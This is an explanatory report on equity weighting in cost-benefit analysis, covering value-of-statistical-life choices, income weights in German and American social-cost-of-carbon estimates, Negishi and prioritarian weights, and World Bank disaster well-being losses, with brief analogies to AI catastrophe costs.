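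Whether the correction makes deaths count equally depends on η and on ε (epsilon), the income elasticity of the VSL. If income rises by 1 percent, the VSL rises by about ε percent. The victim's income is y, the reference income is r, and the VSL at the reference income is V.

1. The VSL at income y is V × (y / r)^ε.
2. The equity weight is (y / r)^(−η).
3. Multiplying them gives a weighted value of V × (y / r)^(ε−η).

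The weighted value of a death is independent of income only if ε = η. If ε is larger, a rich person's death still counts for more after weighting, and if η is larger, a poor person's death counts for more.

With a VSL of 100 times income, ε is 1. At a reference income of $10,000, the values are:

| Annual income | Unweighted | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5 million | $1 million | $0.53 million | $0.2 million |
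| $10,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $2,000 | $0.2 million | $1 million | $1.9 million | $5 million |

The reference income sets the common value of a death. With a reference of $50,000 and η = 1, every death counts as $5 million instead of $1 million. The delegates' demand for a common value "at the higher level" is therefore equivalent to using a rich country's income as the reference, except that this would also multiply every weighted property loss by five.

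The two exponents have opposite effects because of how people trade money for safety. A person will pay for safety until the well-being given up in money equals the well-being gained in survival. The VSL is therefore roughly the well-being a person would lose by dying, divided by the well-being that one more dollar brings. Multiplying by the equity weight cancels the divisor and leaves the loss of well-being from death, in dollars at the reference income. If ε = η, everyone loses the same amount of well-being by dying.

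This makes some combinations of ε and η look suspicious. *The Value of a Statistical Life*, a review of estimates from around the world, puts ε at 0.5 to 0.6. With ε = 0.55 and η = 1, a death at an income of $2,000 counts about 4.3 times as much as a death at $50,000. If this ratio describes only the victims' losses, a poor person loses more well-being by dying than a rich one, which is hard to believe. Either that estimate of ε is too low for comparisons between very rich and very poor countries, or η reflects some dislike of inequality in addition to the falling value of a dollar. An analyst may want to include that extra dislike of inequality but should say so, because otherwise the result looks like a finding about the poor.

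Weighting does not always raise the total. In its summary, the IPCC expected that it would, because estimated damage was a larger share of national income in poor countries. Part of that pattern came from an error by Fankhauser and Tol, who had adjusted damage in poor countries for local prices but then divided it by unadjusted national incomes. For China this gave a loss of 4.7 percent of national income instead of 0.7 percent. Tol called it a "slip in the literature" that had survived many reviews, but according to Meyer and Cooper, the chapter's writing team refused to correct it.

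With the adjustment on both sides, Fankhauser's damages came to 1.6 percent of income in the OECD and 0.9 percent elsewhere. At η = 1, with average world income as the reference, the weighted total is the average percentage loss per person multiplied by world income. Most people live outside the OECD, so the weighted figure would be closer to 0.9 percent, below the unweighted 1.3 percent. Equity weights increase a total only when the poor lose a larger share of their income than the rich. The chapter had left out malaria and malnutrition, which mostly affect the poor.

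### Four ways to value a death

An income-scaled or an equal VSL, each with or without weights, makes four combinations. With an equal VSL of $1 million and η = 1 where weights apply, they give:

| VSL | Weights | Death at $50,000 | Death at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled to income | None | $5 million | $0.2 million |
| Scaled to income | η = 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Equal | None | $1 million | $1 million |
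| Equal | η = 1 | $0.2 million | $5 million |

The 1995 chapter scaled values to income without equity weights. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended income-scaled values for some purposes in 2004, arguing that a uniform value of a statistical life (VSL) can make poorer people buy more safety than they want when they pay for it themselves. Fankhauser and colleagues combined income-scaled values with equity weights, as Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson also recommend. Meyer and Cooper used an equal value for all countries, set at a rich-country level, without weights. In 2001 the IPCC also used an equal, unweighted value for deaths, but set it at a world average.

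There is no obvious case for combining an equal VSL with equity weights, because the equal value already removes the effect of income and the weight then corrects for it a second time. Someone who wants to give extra priority to the worse-off could accept a ratio above one, but the 25-to-1 ratio comes from this double counting, not from any judgement about priority. A modeller can easily make this mistake by taking a single VSL from a government manual, adding deaths and property damage into one loss per country, and then multiplying that loss by the country's weight.

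The safest method for a model that covers many countries may be to keep deaths and monetary losses separate until the end, giving every death the same value and applying equity weights only to the money. This method does not require an estimate of ε. If the common value is the VSL at the reference income, it gives the same result as applying equity weights to income-scaled values when ε = η.

### Deaths abroad in the American carbon estimate

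The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced the same choice when it updated its estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Shimberg reports that the update raised the agency's preferred value from $51 to $190, included deaths for the first time, and departed from past practice by letting the VSL vary with income. The agency issued the final version, *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), to support a rule on emissions from oil and gas production.

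The Revolving Door Project, an American advocacy group, quotes a calculation that the method gives one death in the United States the same value as about 5 deaths in Ukraine, 9 in India or 55 in Somalia, and gives a death in Qatar almost twice the American value. These values are roughly proportional to average incomes adjusted for prices, as they would be with ε near 1. If they are exactly proportional, weights at η = 1 would make all these deaths count equally, and at η = 1.4 a death in Somalia would count about five times as much as one in the United States.

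The EPA could have taken a common value for deaths in all countries from published research. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites a study by the economist Tamma Carleton that values deaths from climate change in two ways, by national income and by average world income.

The agency's method also reflects individual choices less closely than it appears to. American agencies ordinarily use one VSL for all Americans, so a cleaner in Mississippi counts the same as a banker in Manhattan. Yet the method gives a rich businessman in Mogadishu the low value of an average Somali. Willingness to pay varies with income within countries as well as between them, so a method that adjusts only for differences between countries needs further justification.

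### Respecting trade-offs or pricing lives by wealth

The best argument for scaling the value of a death to income is that it respects how people want to spend their own money. The strongest objection is that it assigns a low cost to endangering the poor. Both can be right, because the argument applies when people pay for their own protection and the objection applies when someone else pays.

Suppose a programme cuts the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people who earn $2,000 a year. It prevents one expected death and costs $500,000. At a VSL of $200,000, each person would pay up to $20 for the extra safety. Either the people at risk pay for the programme themselves, at $50 each, or people who earn $50,000 a year pay for it.

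| Method (η = 1 where weighted) | The people at risk pay | People on $50,000 pay |
|---|---|---|
| Income-scaled VSL, no weights | Fails: cost $0.5 million, benefit $0.2 million | Fails: cost $0.5 million, benefit $0.2 million |
| Income-scaled VSL, weights | Fails: cost $2.5 million, benefit $1 million | Passes: cost $0.1 million, benefit $1 million |
| Equal VSL, no weights | Passes: cost $0.5 million, benefit $1 million | Passes: cost $0.5 million, benefit $1 million |
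| Equal VSL, weights | Passes: cost $2.5 million, benefit $5 million | Passes: cost $0.1 million, benefit $5 million |

Both methods that use an equal VSL throughout would make poor people spend $50 each on safety that they value at $20. They might need the money for food or medicine, and overruling them is a strange way to show respect for their lives. Income-scaled values without weights avoid that mistake but treat the second version in exactly the same way, as though a dollar from someone on $50,000 were as hard to give up as a dollar from someone on $2,000. Only income-scaled values with weights distinguish the two cases. (Equal values for deaths, with weights on the money alone, give the same two answers.)

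Climate change looks more like the second version, because rich countries produced much of the pollution. *Equitable Cost-Benefit Analysis of Climate Change* says that conventional analysis follows a "victim pays principle", since it takes a world without climate policy as the starting point and expects the countries that suffer most to persuade the large emitters to cut back. An AI company in a rich country that releases a dangerous model puts people abroad in a similar position. They did not choose the risk, and asking what they would pay to remove it assumes that the company had a right to impose it.

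Meyer and Cooper would therefore ask what compensation people would accept for bearing the risk. Income limits what people can pay, but not what they can ask for in compensation. The question is fair when someone else causes the harm, but the answers are hard to use. When Meyer and Cooper asked a small group of British people what lump sum they would accept for a higher risk of malaria, the replies ranged from £5,000 to £1 million. The question also might not produce equal values for rich and poor people. A given sum does more for someone with an income of $2,000 than for someone with an income of $50,000, so the poorer person might well accept less.

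Defenders of unweighted values can also reply that if people on $50,000 are willing to give up $500,000, they could hand $50 to each of the 10,000 people at risk, who would prefer the cash to safety worth $20 to them. Buying the safety programme instead wastes $300,000 of possible benefit. The logic is correct, and it favours cash whenever someone will actually send it. The IPCC's summary accepts separating efficiency from equity only where "effective institutions exist or can be created" to redistribute the costs. The AI laws in California and New York create no such institution.

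## Income weights in the German and American social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does to people everywhere, now and in the future, measured in today's money. Governments use it to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions, because avoiding a tonne is worthwhile if it costs less than the damage. That damage falls on countries with very different incomes, so equity weights can change the figure greatly. Germany's environment agency uses them. The United States allowed them in 2023 but withdrew permission fifteen months later.

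### How a tonne gets a price

The German figure comes from the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE), also one of three models behind the EPA's estimate of $190. *Handbook on Environmental Value Factors* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025) describes how GIVE works. Projections of population and economic growth determine future emissions. A climate module turns the emissions into temperatures and sea levels, and a damage module turns those into losses. The model then discounts the losses to the present and repeats the whole calculation many times with different assumptions.

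GIVE covers only four kinds of damage. In its standard unweighted version, heat deaths make up 49 percent of the total, lost farm output 45 percent, energy use in buildings about 5 percent and sea level rise about 1 percent. How an analyst values a death in a poor country therefore determines about half of the estimate before any weight is applied. GIVE leaves out conflict, migration, extreme weather and tipping points, and Eser and colleagues expect fuller coverage to raise the estimate at least tenfold.

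Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, write the weighted version as a sum over every person and every year t, averaged over possible futures:

SCC = sum of [ damage × (reference consumption / consumption)^η ÷ (1 + δ)^t ]

The middle factor is the equity weight. The last factor contains δ (delta), the pure rate of time preference, which reduces the value of future well-being only because it comes later.

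A single tonne of emissions costs any one person a tiny amount, so the income weight is almost exact. But Zito Guerriero and colleagues warn that multiplying the per-tonne result by a large quantity of emissions understates the harm.

### Early weighted estimates

Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024), writing in *Science*, measured the effect the American rules would have had. They credit the weighting method to earlier economists, including Christian Azar and Thomas Sterner, who published a paper on it in 1996. Anthoff and colleagues showed that weights can change the sign of the result, and their estimates differed by two orders of magnitude depending on the reference region.

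Suppose, for example, that the warming from a tonne of emissions saves people on $50,000 a year $12 in heating bills and costs people on $2,000 a year $8 in lost crops. The unweighted total is a gain of $4, so the tonne appears beneficial. With η = 1 and a reference income of $10,000, the weighted gain is $2.40 and the weighted loss is $40, so the tonne does $37.60 of net harm.

Anthoff and colleagues also found that the effect of raising η depends on which projection of the future is used. Projections differ in the amount of warming and in how fast poor countries catch up with rich ones, and that speed affects the weights.

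### A nearly eightfold increase

Prest and colleagues applied the American government's 2023 method to GIVE. They multiplied each country's damage by a weight based on its income relative to US median income, with η = 1.4. A country with half the US income gets a weight of 2.6, and one with a third gets nearly 5. US median income per head is above roughly the 90th percentile of the world distribution, so more than nine-tenths of people get a weight above one.

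The weights multiplied the social cost of carbon by nearly 8. The factor ranged from roughly 4 to 10 for values of η from 1 to 1.5, and was more than 25 at η = 2. These factors are ratios of weighted to unweighted runs with the same discounting, and they barely changed when Prest and colleagues varied δ.

The dollar amounts did change with δ. At 0.1 percent a year, the weighted cost was more than $1,300 a tonne, compared with the EPA's $190 and GIVE's own unweighted $185. At 1.5 percent, it was $400. Dividing both weighted figures by the factor of nearly 8 gives unweighted costs of roughly $170 and $50. Comparing $1,300 with $190 therefore fairly shows the weights' effect, but only because a δ of 0.1 percent happens to give an unweighted cost close to the EPA's. Comparing $400 with $190 would wrongly suggest that the weights only double the cost.

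The factor of 8 also depends on using an American income as the reference. With η = 1.4, a reference income one-fifth as high would divide every weighted figure by 9.5, reducing $1,300 to about $137, which is less than the unweighted cost. The $1,300 measures only how much a person with the median American income should be willing to give up to prevent a tonne of emissions, if that person's loss counts on the same scale as everyone else's.

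Prest and colleagues used one income per country, and they expect that weights for groups within countries would raise the estimate further. They also compared the effect of weighting with the effect of standing, meaning whose losses count. An American agency can ignore damage to foreigners, count it dollar for dollar, or count it with weights. Counting foreign damage dollar for dollar instead of ignoring it can change the estimate by an order of magnitude, and adding weights changes it almost as much again. Two analysts who agree about the climate could therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of around 80.

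### Why the cost falls and then rises with η

Raising η makes the weights on poor victims larger, so one might expect the weighted cost to rise steadily. Prest and colleagues found a U-shaped curve instead, as had earlier studies. The reason is that η has three roles in the formula:

- It sets risk aversion. A dollar lost in a future where people have become poor counts for more than a dollar lost in a prosperous one.
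- It sets part of the discount rate. Economists usually write this rate as δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of the economy, so a higher η gives less weight to damage suffered by richer descendants.
- In a weighted estimate, it also sets how much more a loss counts in a poor country than in a rich one.

The second and third roles have opposite effects. Suppose a tonne does $100 of damage a century from now, $80 of it to a rich group and $20 to a poor one. The rich group's income grows from $50,000 to $150,000 by then, and the poor group's from $2,000 to $20,000. The reference income is $50,000 today, and δ is zero. The last column leaves out the income weights and discounts all the damage by the growth of average income. Average income rises about fourfold if there are four poor people for each rich one.

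| η | Damage to the rich group, weighted | Damage to the poor group, weighted | Weighted total | Total without income weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $20 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.5 | $46 | $32 | $78 | $50 |
| 1 | $27 | $50 | $77 | $25 |
| 1.5 | $15 | $79 | $94 | $13 |
| 2 | $9 | $125 | $134 | $6 |

The rich group will have three times the reference income, so a higher η shrinks its weighted loss. The poor group will still be below the reference income after a century of fast growth, so a higher η magnifies its weighted loss. The first effect is stronger at low values of η because most of the damage falls on the rich group, and the second is stronger at high values, so the total falls and then rises as η increases. Without income weights, the total falls as η increases and never rises.

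Most of the losses from an AI-assisted attack on banks or power grids would come within months, before incomes had time to grow. η would then have almost no effect through discounting, so the part of the curve that falls as η rises would almost disappear. If the reference income is $50,000 and nobody affected earns more, a higher η can only increase the weighted loss.

Risk aversion would still matter, especially if a catastrophe could make whole countries poor. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that the expected damage from a tonne can grow without limit if η is above zero and extreme outcomes are likely enough. Zito Guerriero and colleagues see this as a reason for precaution, but also as a sign that cost-benefit analysis cannot be used to determine how much to spend in such cases.

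### Estimating η

Economists commonly estimate η from the risks that people accept. Suppose someone who earns $10,000 a year is offered a coin toss that doubles their income on heads and reduces it on tails. If people judge gambles by their expected well-being, economists can calculate η from the largest loss the person would accept. That loss is the full $10,000 at η = 0, $5,000 at η = 1, about $4,200 at η = 1.4 and about $3,300 at η = 2.

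These answers are fairly close, but they imply very different weights. A dollar lost by someone with an income of $2,000 a year counts 25 times as much as a dollar lost by someone with $50,000 if the person would risk $5,000, and 625 times as much if the person would risk $3,300. A small error in measuring attitudes to risk therefore produces a very large error in the weights between rich and poor countries.

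*Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon* (Adler, Anthoff and colleagues, 2017) reports that estimates from risk-taking often lie between 0.5 and 3, about the same range as climate economists use, and takes 1 as its central value. Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics for the British government also used 1, and William Nordhaus, who built some of the first climate-economy models, moved from 1 to 2. The American government's 1.4 came from a survey of evidence on risk, saving and other behaviour. A value between 1 and 2 is a reasonable reading of this evidence, although most of it concerns people's own choices rather than how much a society should dislike inequality.

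### American, German and British rules

The American method came from Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's instructions to federal agencies on judging the costs and benefits of regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the November 2023 version let agencies choose whether to use weights and which groups to compare. Agencies that used weights also had to produce an unweighted estimate, but they could present the weighted one as their main estimate unless it was less informative about welfare. A footnote let them replace 1.4 with another value of η if they thought it suited the regulation better.

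The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. The Office of Management and Budget rescinded it on February 12, 2025, according to the White House list of memoranda, and reinstated the 2003 version. Prest and colleagues note that agencies following the 2003 version had often offered no more than a qualitative discussion of who gains and who loses. The EPA's $190 social cost of carbon never included income weights.

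Later decisions have moved further from weighting. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced the 2023 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes with the 1992 version. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the EPA announced in January 2026 that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of air pollution rules while it considered other techniques. An equity weight multiplies a dollar value, so it cannot be applied to these benefits if the agency does not calculate one. Some economists still hope to revive the approach. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) suggests that agencies and the National Science Foundation work together on model analyses for different types of regulation.

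Germany's environment agency, by contrast, has recommended income weights since the first edition of its handbook in 2007. For a tonne emitted in 2025, Eser and colleagues recommend €990 if future well-being counts fully (δ = 0) and €345 if it is discounted at 1 percent a year (δ = 1 percent), which makes well-being 60 years from now count 55 percent as much as well-being today. They ask analysts who use one figure to test their results with the other.

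The handbook's chapter on greenhouse gases does not state a value for η, but it says that damage in a country with a tenth of the income counts ten times as much, which is true only if η is 1. With the American value of 1.4, the same damage would count 25 times as much.

| | United States, November 2023 to February 2025 | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Status of weights | Optional, with an unweighted result required | Part of the recommended figure |
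| η | 1.4 by default | 1, implied by the handbook's example |
| Reference income | US median | German average |
| Cost of a tonne | Official figure $190, unweighted; over $1,300 in the calculation by Prest and colleagues | €990 or €345 |

The two weighted estimates do not independently confirm each other, because both come from the GIVE model. David Anthoff, who worked on the American calculation, also added the weights for the German agency, and Prest and colleagues disclose that the agency paid him as a consultant. Germany, which kept the weights, also has less use for them than the United States, because American regulators rely on cost-benefit analysis far more than regulators elsewhere.

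Britain allows income weights but does not build them into one official carbon figure. A government assessment of carbon costs by Richard Clarkson and Kathryn Deyes used them as early as 2002. The 2026 Green Book encourages weighting where relevant, but it counts only value to UK residents, so its weights adjust for income differences within the UK and would not apply to the losses of a farmer in Bangladesh.

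### Taxes, transfers and compensation

Researchers have largely stopped applying equity weights to carbon damages. In a database of 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon, Zito Guerriero and colleagues found that almost 40 percent of those published from 2000 to 2005 used some form of equity weighting, compared with fewer than 5 percent of those published from 2020 to 2025. Most of the studies use average world consumption, which leaves out differences between rich and poor people of the same generation.

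A common argument for leaving the weights out is that governments should redistribute through taxes and transfers. On this view, they should choose the policies with the largest total gain in dollars, then move money directly if they dislike the resulting distribution. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks gave this idea its usual form in 1939, when they proposed that a policy is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do.

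Amartya Sen replies that the compensation test is either redundant or unacceptable. If the winners do pay the losers, everyone is better off and nobody needs a special test to approve the policy. If they don't, the losers gain nothing from the possibility of payment. Eser and colleagues accept that weights would be unnecessary if polluters compensated their victims immediately, but consider this unrealistic between regions and between generations.

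With income weights, an American policy that spends $1,000 to avoid a tonne of emissions passes the cost-benefit test, although it prevents roughly $170 of unweighted damage. The argument that victims would rather have the cash is harder to apply to carbon, because many of them are not yet born. Investing the money for them helps only if somebody passes on the returns a century later. Eser and colleagues make this point about discounting, and it applies equally to income weights.

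The case for leaving redistribution to taxes is strong within a country. Congress, for example, can compensate poor Americans for a costly regulation. But no government can routinely tax Americans to pay Somalis. For an AI catastrophe, the strength of this case depends on whether an insurance fund or a treaty would actually pay the foreign victims.

### A moral choice with or without weights

Weighting by η involves a moral judgement, and so does leaving the total unweighted, which sets η to zero between people. Adler and colleagues say that choosing how to add up well-being is an ethical matter that no observation can settle. A further complaint, that η brings a moral judgement into what should be a technical estimate, therefore applies to unweighted totals too.

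Many climate models apply that judgement inconsistently. They assume that extra money matters less to richer people when discounting the future, but not when comparing countries. With η = 1.4, they count a dollar lost by someone in 2100 with three times today's income as 21 cents, but count a dollar lost by someone living today on one twenty-fifth of an American income as one dollar.

The charge of inconsistency does not apply to analysts who, like Nordhaus, base discount rates on market interest rates, which reflect what money could earn if invested elsewhere. They make no claim about how much a dollar is worth to richer people, so they have no η to apply across countries. The American government took its default discount rate of 2 percent mainly from the returns on Treasury bonds, and Febrizio and colleagues found that the final circular largely removed the draft's discussion of the formula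 that links discounting to η. The government used an η of 1.4 for income weights and for risk, and a market rate to discount over time.

Analysts can also coherently use a different η for inequality between people alive today than for inequality between generations, but they need to argue for the difference rather than set η to zero for people alive today without comment.

### Whose costs to weight

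According to both Prest and colleagues and the 2023 circular, weighted benefits have to be compared with weighted costs. Weighting only the benefits doesn't affect the result when the people who pay have the median American income, because their weight is one, but it can reverse the result when they are poorer. At η = 1.4, a cost of $500 a tonne that falls on people with half the median income has a weighted value of about $1,320. A policy with a weighted benefit of $1,300 a tonne therefore narrowly fails, although it would pass easily if the cost were left unweighted.

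The German figures can lead to this error too. They treat everyone in Germany as having the average income, so an analyst who compares €990 with the cost of a heating rule has to remember that poor tenants may bear much of that cost.

Adler and colleagues give a general method for policies whose costs fall on several regions. They calculate how much well-being each region loses per dollar of cost, average these amounts weighted by each region's share of the total cost, and use the average to convert the damage into dollars. The social cost of carbon was far lower when they assumed that every region pays in proportion to its consumption than when they assumed that the United States pays for everything.

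AI safety measures would often resemble the American case. If a developer in California spends $10 million on testing, most of the cost probably falls on shareholders and customers in rich countries, so a high reference income is appropriate. If the developer instead withdraws a cheap medical model from clinics in Kenya, some of the cost falls on people with low incomes, and that part should get the same large weight as their losses in a catastrophe.

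### Negishi weights

Some climate models use regional weights that do the reverse of equity weights. They are called Negishi weights, after Takashi Negishi, who proved a theorem about competitive markets that the models rely on. As Lang (2026) explains in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, the model multiplies each region's well-being by a number inversely proportional to the well-being an extra dollar adds there. At η = 1, an extra dollar adds 25 times as much well-being for a person on $2,000 a year as for a person on $50,000, but the model counts the richer person's well-being 25 times as heavily, so a dollar counts the same everywhere.

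These models search for the policy that produces the most total well-being. Without Negishi weights, that policy would move huge sums from rich regions to poor ones, which modellers regarded as politically impossible. They also wanted a single carbon price for all countries because it cuts emissions at the lowest total cost. Negishi weights make the existing distribution of income ideal by the model's measure, so the best policy has no such transfers and a single carbon price.

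Critics object that this treats the well-being of the rich as more valuable. They also point out that some models change the weights from year to year, which distorts how much each region saves.

Lang shows that modellers can rule out transfers without using Negishi weights. He prohibits transfers directly in a climate model called RICE and counts everyone's well-being equally. The best single carbon price for 2025 is then about 15 percent higher than with Negishi weights. If prices can differ between countries, rich countries should charge more and poor countries less, and total emissions are 21 percent lower.

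A 15 percent increase is far smaller than the factor of 8 in the American calculation, mainly because Lang gives extra weight to poor people's losses when counting the cost of cutting emissions as well as the damage. Under a single world carbon price, poor countries pay too, and their payments get a high weight. Prest and colleagues measured only the damage and stated it in the dollars of well-off Americans. The studies also use different models, and Lang calculates the best policy, while Prest and colleagues price one more tonne on an expected path. Equal concern for everyone thus supports a much higher carbon price if only Americans pay it, but only a slightly higher one if the whole world does.

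Lang's result, a higher single price, holds only if poorer nations would prefer a higher price than richer ones. In RICE, Africa prefers a price more than twice as high as the United States does, because it suffers the greatest damage and has the fastest population growth. A hazard that mainly threatened rich countries but cost poor countries a lot to prevent would lower the single price.

### Extra priority for the worse off

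The equity weights used for carbon so far are utilitarian. They give a poor person's dollar more weight only because it buys more well-being. Prioritarianism is the view that the worse-off deserve extra priority beyond this. If two people would benefit equally from a gift, a prioritarian would give it to the one with the worse life.

Adler and colleagues turn this view into a formula with two more parameters. The first, γ (gamma), sets the strength of the priority, and at zero the method becomes utilitarian. The second is a very low level of consumption, written c₀ here, from which they measure well-being. They set it at $500 a year, close to extreme poverty. The value of a dollar to a person who consumes c is then proportional to

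c^(−η) × [u(c) − u(c₀)]^(−γ)

The first part is the familiar utilitarian weight, and the second is the extra priority. With η = 1, γ = 1 and a reference income of $10,000, the weights are:

| Annual income | Utilitarian weight | Extra priority | Prioritarian weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2,000 | 5 | 2.2 | 10.8 |

A dollar lost at the low income now counts 83 times as much as one lost at the high income. A utilitarian with η = 1.4 gets a ratio of 91, so two officials with different moral views could recommend almost the same policy. But they would disagree about people close to destitution. At an income of $600 a year, the prioritarian weight is about 274, while the utilitarian weight at η = 1.4 is about 51. The prioritarian weight grows without limit as consumption approaches c₀, here $500, so a careless choice of c₀ is dangerous when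 a disaster could push people that low.

Adler and colleagues calculated the social cost of carbon in RICE with this method and no pure time preference. If the United States pays, the cost is between $2,000 and $5,100 a tonne, depending on η. For every η of at least 0.5, it is higher than the utilitarian cost with δ at 1 percent, although the gap narrows as η rises. Their calculation differs from the utilitarian one both by adding priority for the worse off and by removing the discount on future well-being, and removing the discount raises the cost by itself.

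Giving extra priority to the worse off can even reduce the social cost of carbon. If Africans pay for cutting emissions today, a higher γ lowers the amount they should spend, because today's Africans are poorer than every future population in the model. This result depends on RICE's assumption that every region's economy keeps growing. If warming stopped growth in the poorest countries, the people this spending protects could be as poor as those who pay for it.

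## The World Bank's well-being losses and the use of vulnerability scores

A tonne of carbon does almost no harm to any one person, so a single income weight is enough to measure the harm well. But a flood can take most of what a household owns, and replacing it may take years. World Bank economists have modelled this recovery period, and in their model the harm depends on people's savings and sources of income as well as how much they earn. The European Union and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) use a simpler tool, a vulnerability score for each place.

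### From a destroyed asset to a well-being loss

Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues (2025), in *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters*, apply the model to 132 countries. It works in five steps:

1. Take a country's expected damage from floods, earthquakes, tsunamis and tropical cyclones.
2. Divide the damage among five representative households, one for each fifth of the population by income. The split depends on what each household owns, how exposed its home is and how strong the building is.
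3. Convert lost assets into lost income, using the average income that a dollar of assets produces. Only affected households lose income from work. Capital income, social transfers and remittances depend on the whole economy, so everyone loses a little of those.
4. Calculate the fall in consumption. Affected households earn less and also pay for rebuilding. Savings and aid soften the fall, but people must replenish the savings later and share the cost of the aid.
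5. Convert consumption into utility and add it up over households and years. The well-being loss is the uniform fall in national consumption that would do the same harm.

In step 4, each household rebuilds at the speed that minimizes its loss of well-being. Suppose a household with an income of $2,000 loses $1,200 of assets that produced $240 a year. It has no savings, gets no aid and rebuilds at a steady pace. The last column, calculated at η = 1.5 without discounting, expresses the harm as the equivalent number of dollars lost in small amounts while the household has its normal income.

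| Years to rebuild | Income lost | Income lost plus rebuilding cost | Well-being loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $1,320 | $2,860 |
| 3 | $360 | $1,560 | $1,960 |
| 6 | $720 | $1,920 | $2,200 |

Rebuilding over three years is the best of the three options. Rebuilding in one year costs the least money but leaves the household only $680 to live on that year. Rebuilding over six years keeps consumption higher at first, but the household goes without part of its income for much longer.

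Socio-economic resilience is the asset loss divided by the well-being loss. If disasters destroy $100 million of assets a year and the well-being loss is $200 million, resilience is 50 percent. The United States scores 55 percent and Haiti 31 percent.

### Estimates for 117 and then 132 countries

*Unbreakable* (Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues, 2017) used an early version of the model, covering 117 countries, to estimate that natural disasters do as much harm each year as a $520 billion fall in consumption, 60 percent more than the asset losses. It also estimated that better insurance, banking, safety nets and early warning would be worth $100 billion a year. Much of that gain would not show up in a total of property damage, because a cash payment after a flood does not undo the damage. *Socioeconomic resilience* (Hallegatte, Bangalore and Vogt-Schilb, 2016) estimated the benefit of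 such payments at $1.30 or more per dollar.

In the 2025 study, each dollar of asset loss does as much harm, on average, as a $2 uniform national fall in consumption. The poorest fifth of people in each country bear only 9 percent of the asset losses but 33 percent of the well-being losses. Those shares imply that a dollar of damage does about five times as much harm in the poorest fifth as in the rest of the population. Compared with high-income countries, low-income countries lose 67 percent more well-being per dollar of damage and take 56 percent longer to recover. (The rise from $1.60 to $2 does not show that disasters have become more harmful, since the countries and the data also changed.)

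### How far the results depend on η

Middelanis and colleagues set η to 1.5 and discount the future at 6 percent a year. Their published code runs a baseline, ten policy options and a case in which nobody has savings. None of the simulations listed in the replication package varies η.

Some of the effect would remain if η were zero. *Coverage or Intensity of Support?* (Middelanis, Jafino and Kawasoe, 2026), a follow-up covering 131 countries, reports the loss of consumption that links asset losses to well-being losses. Disasters destroy $589 billion of assets a year, which lowers consumption by $758 billion and well-being by the equivalent of $1,143 billion. Each dollar of damage therefore reduces consumption by $1.29 and well-being by the equivalent of $1.94. At η = 0, only the money would matter, and households would rebuild as fast as possible to avoid losing income, so the well-being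 figure could not be much above $1.29. At least 65 cents of the $1.94 comes from the utility function.

The table below uses the illustrative household to show where η has its effect. The household picks the best whole number of years for rebuilding, and the average income in its country is $10,000. For simplicity, the weight uses that average as the reference income.

| η | Best rebuilding time | Loss at the household's own income | Weight | Weighted loss |
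|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | $1,790 | 5 | $8,950 |
| 1.5 | 3 years | $1,960 | 11.2 | $21,900 |
| 2 | 3 years | $2,120 | 25 | $53,100 |

Raising η from 1 to 2 increases the household's loss by less than a fifth when measured at its own income, but makes the weighted loss rise almost sixfold. Nearly all the sensitivity to η comes from comparing this household with richer ones.

The same reasoning gives a rough test of the result for the poorest fifth, who bear 9 percent of the damage but 33 percent of the well-being losses at η = 1.5. If income weights explained the whole gap, their share of well-being losses would be about 22 percent at η = 1 and 46 percent at η = 2. These figures are approximate because slower recovery and smaller savings also contribute to the gap. They suggest that the poorest fifth's share of well-being losses is at least twice their share of the damage at any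 η from 1 to 2, but the 33 percent figure depends heavily on the choice of 1.5.

### Weights that stop at the border

The 67 percent gap between poor and rich countries looks small beside the 25-to-1 weights used elsewhere for incomes of $2,000 and $50,000. It is smaller because the World Bank's method converts each country's losses into a fall in that country's own consumption. The method gives a poor Haitian's loss more weight than a rich Haitian's, but it doesn't give a dollar lost in Haiti more weight than a dollar lost in the United States.

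With η = 1.5, a country with an average income of $2,000 would get 125 times the weight of one with an average income of $50,000. Multiplying by 1.67 would make a dollar of damage in the poorer country count about 210 times as much as one in the richer country. The $1,143 billion world total leaves out the factor of 125 because it adds up national amounts. China, the United States and India have the largest well-being losses in that total, mainly because their economies are so big.

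A finance minister comparing projects within one country doesn't need an extra weight for income differences between countries. But an analyst who simply added the World Bank's national figures for an AI catastrophe affecting several countries would weight losses within each country and ignore income differences between them. Adding a weight between countries is easy, but it brings back the objections to income weights from the debate over carbon.

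### Savings, jobs and transfers

A country's income predicts its resilience only loosely. In a simple regression by Middelanis and colleagues, income per person accounts for 54 percent of the variation between countries. Countries with similar incomes can be far apart:

| Country | Income per person, adjusted for prices | Resilience | Well-being loss per dollar of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | $3,673 | 18 percent | $5.62 |
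| Tajikistan | $4,472 | 77 percent | $1.29 |
| India | $9,160 | 30 percent | $3.31 |
| Philippines | $9,901 | 55 percent | $1.83 |
| Colombia | $18,325 | 31 percent | $3.23 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | $19,829 | 57 percent | $1.74 |
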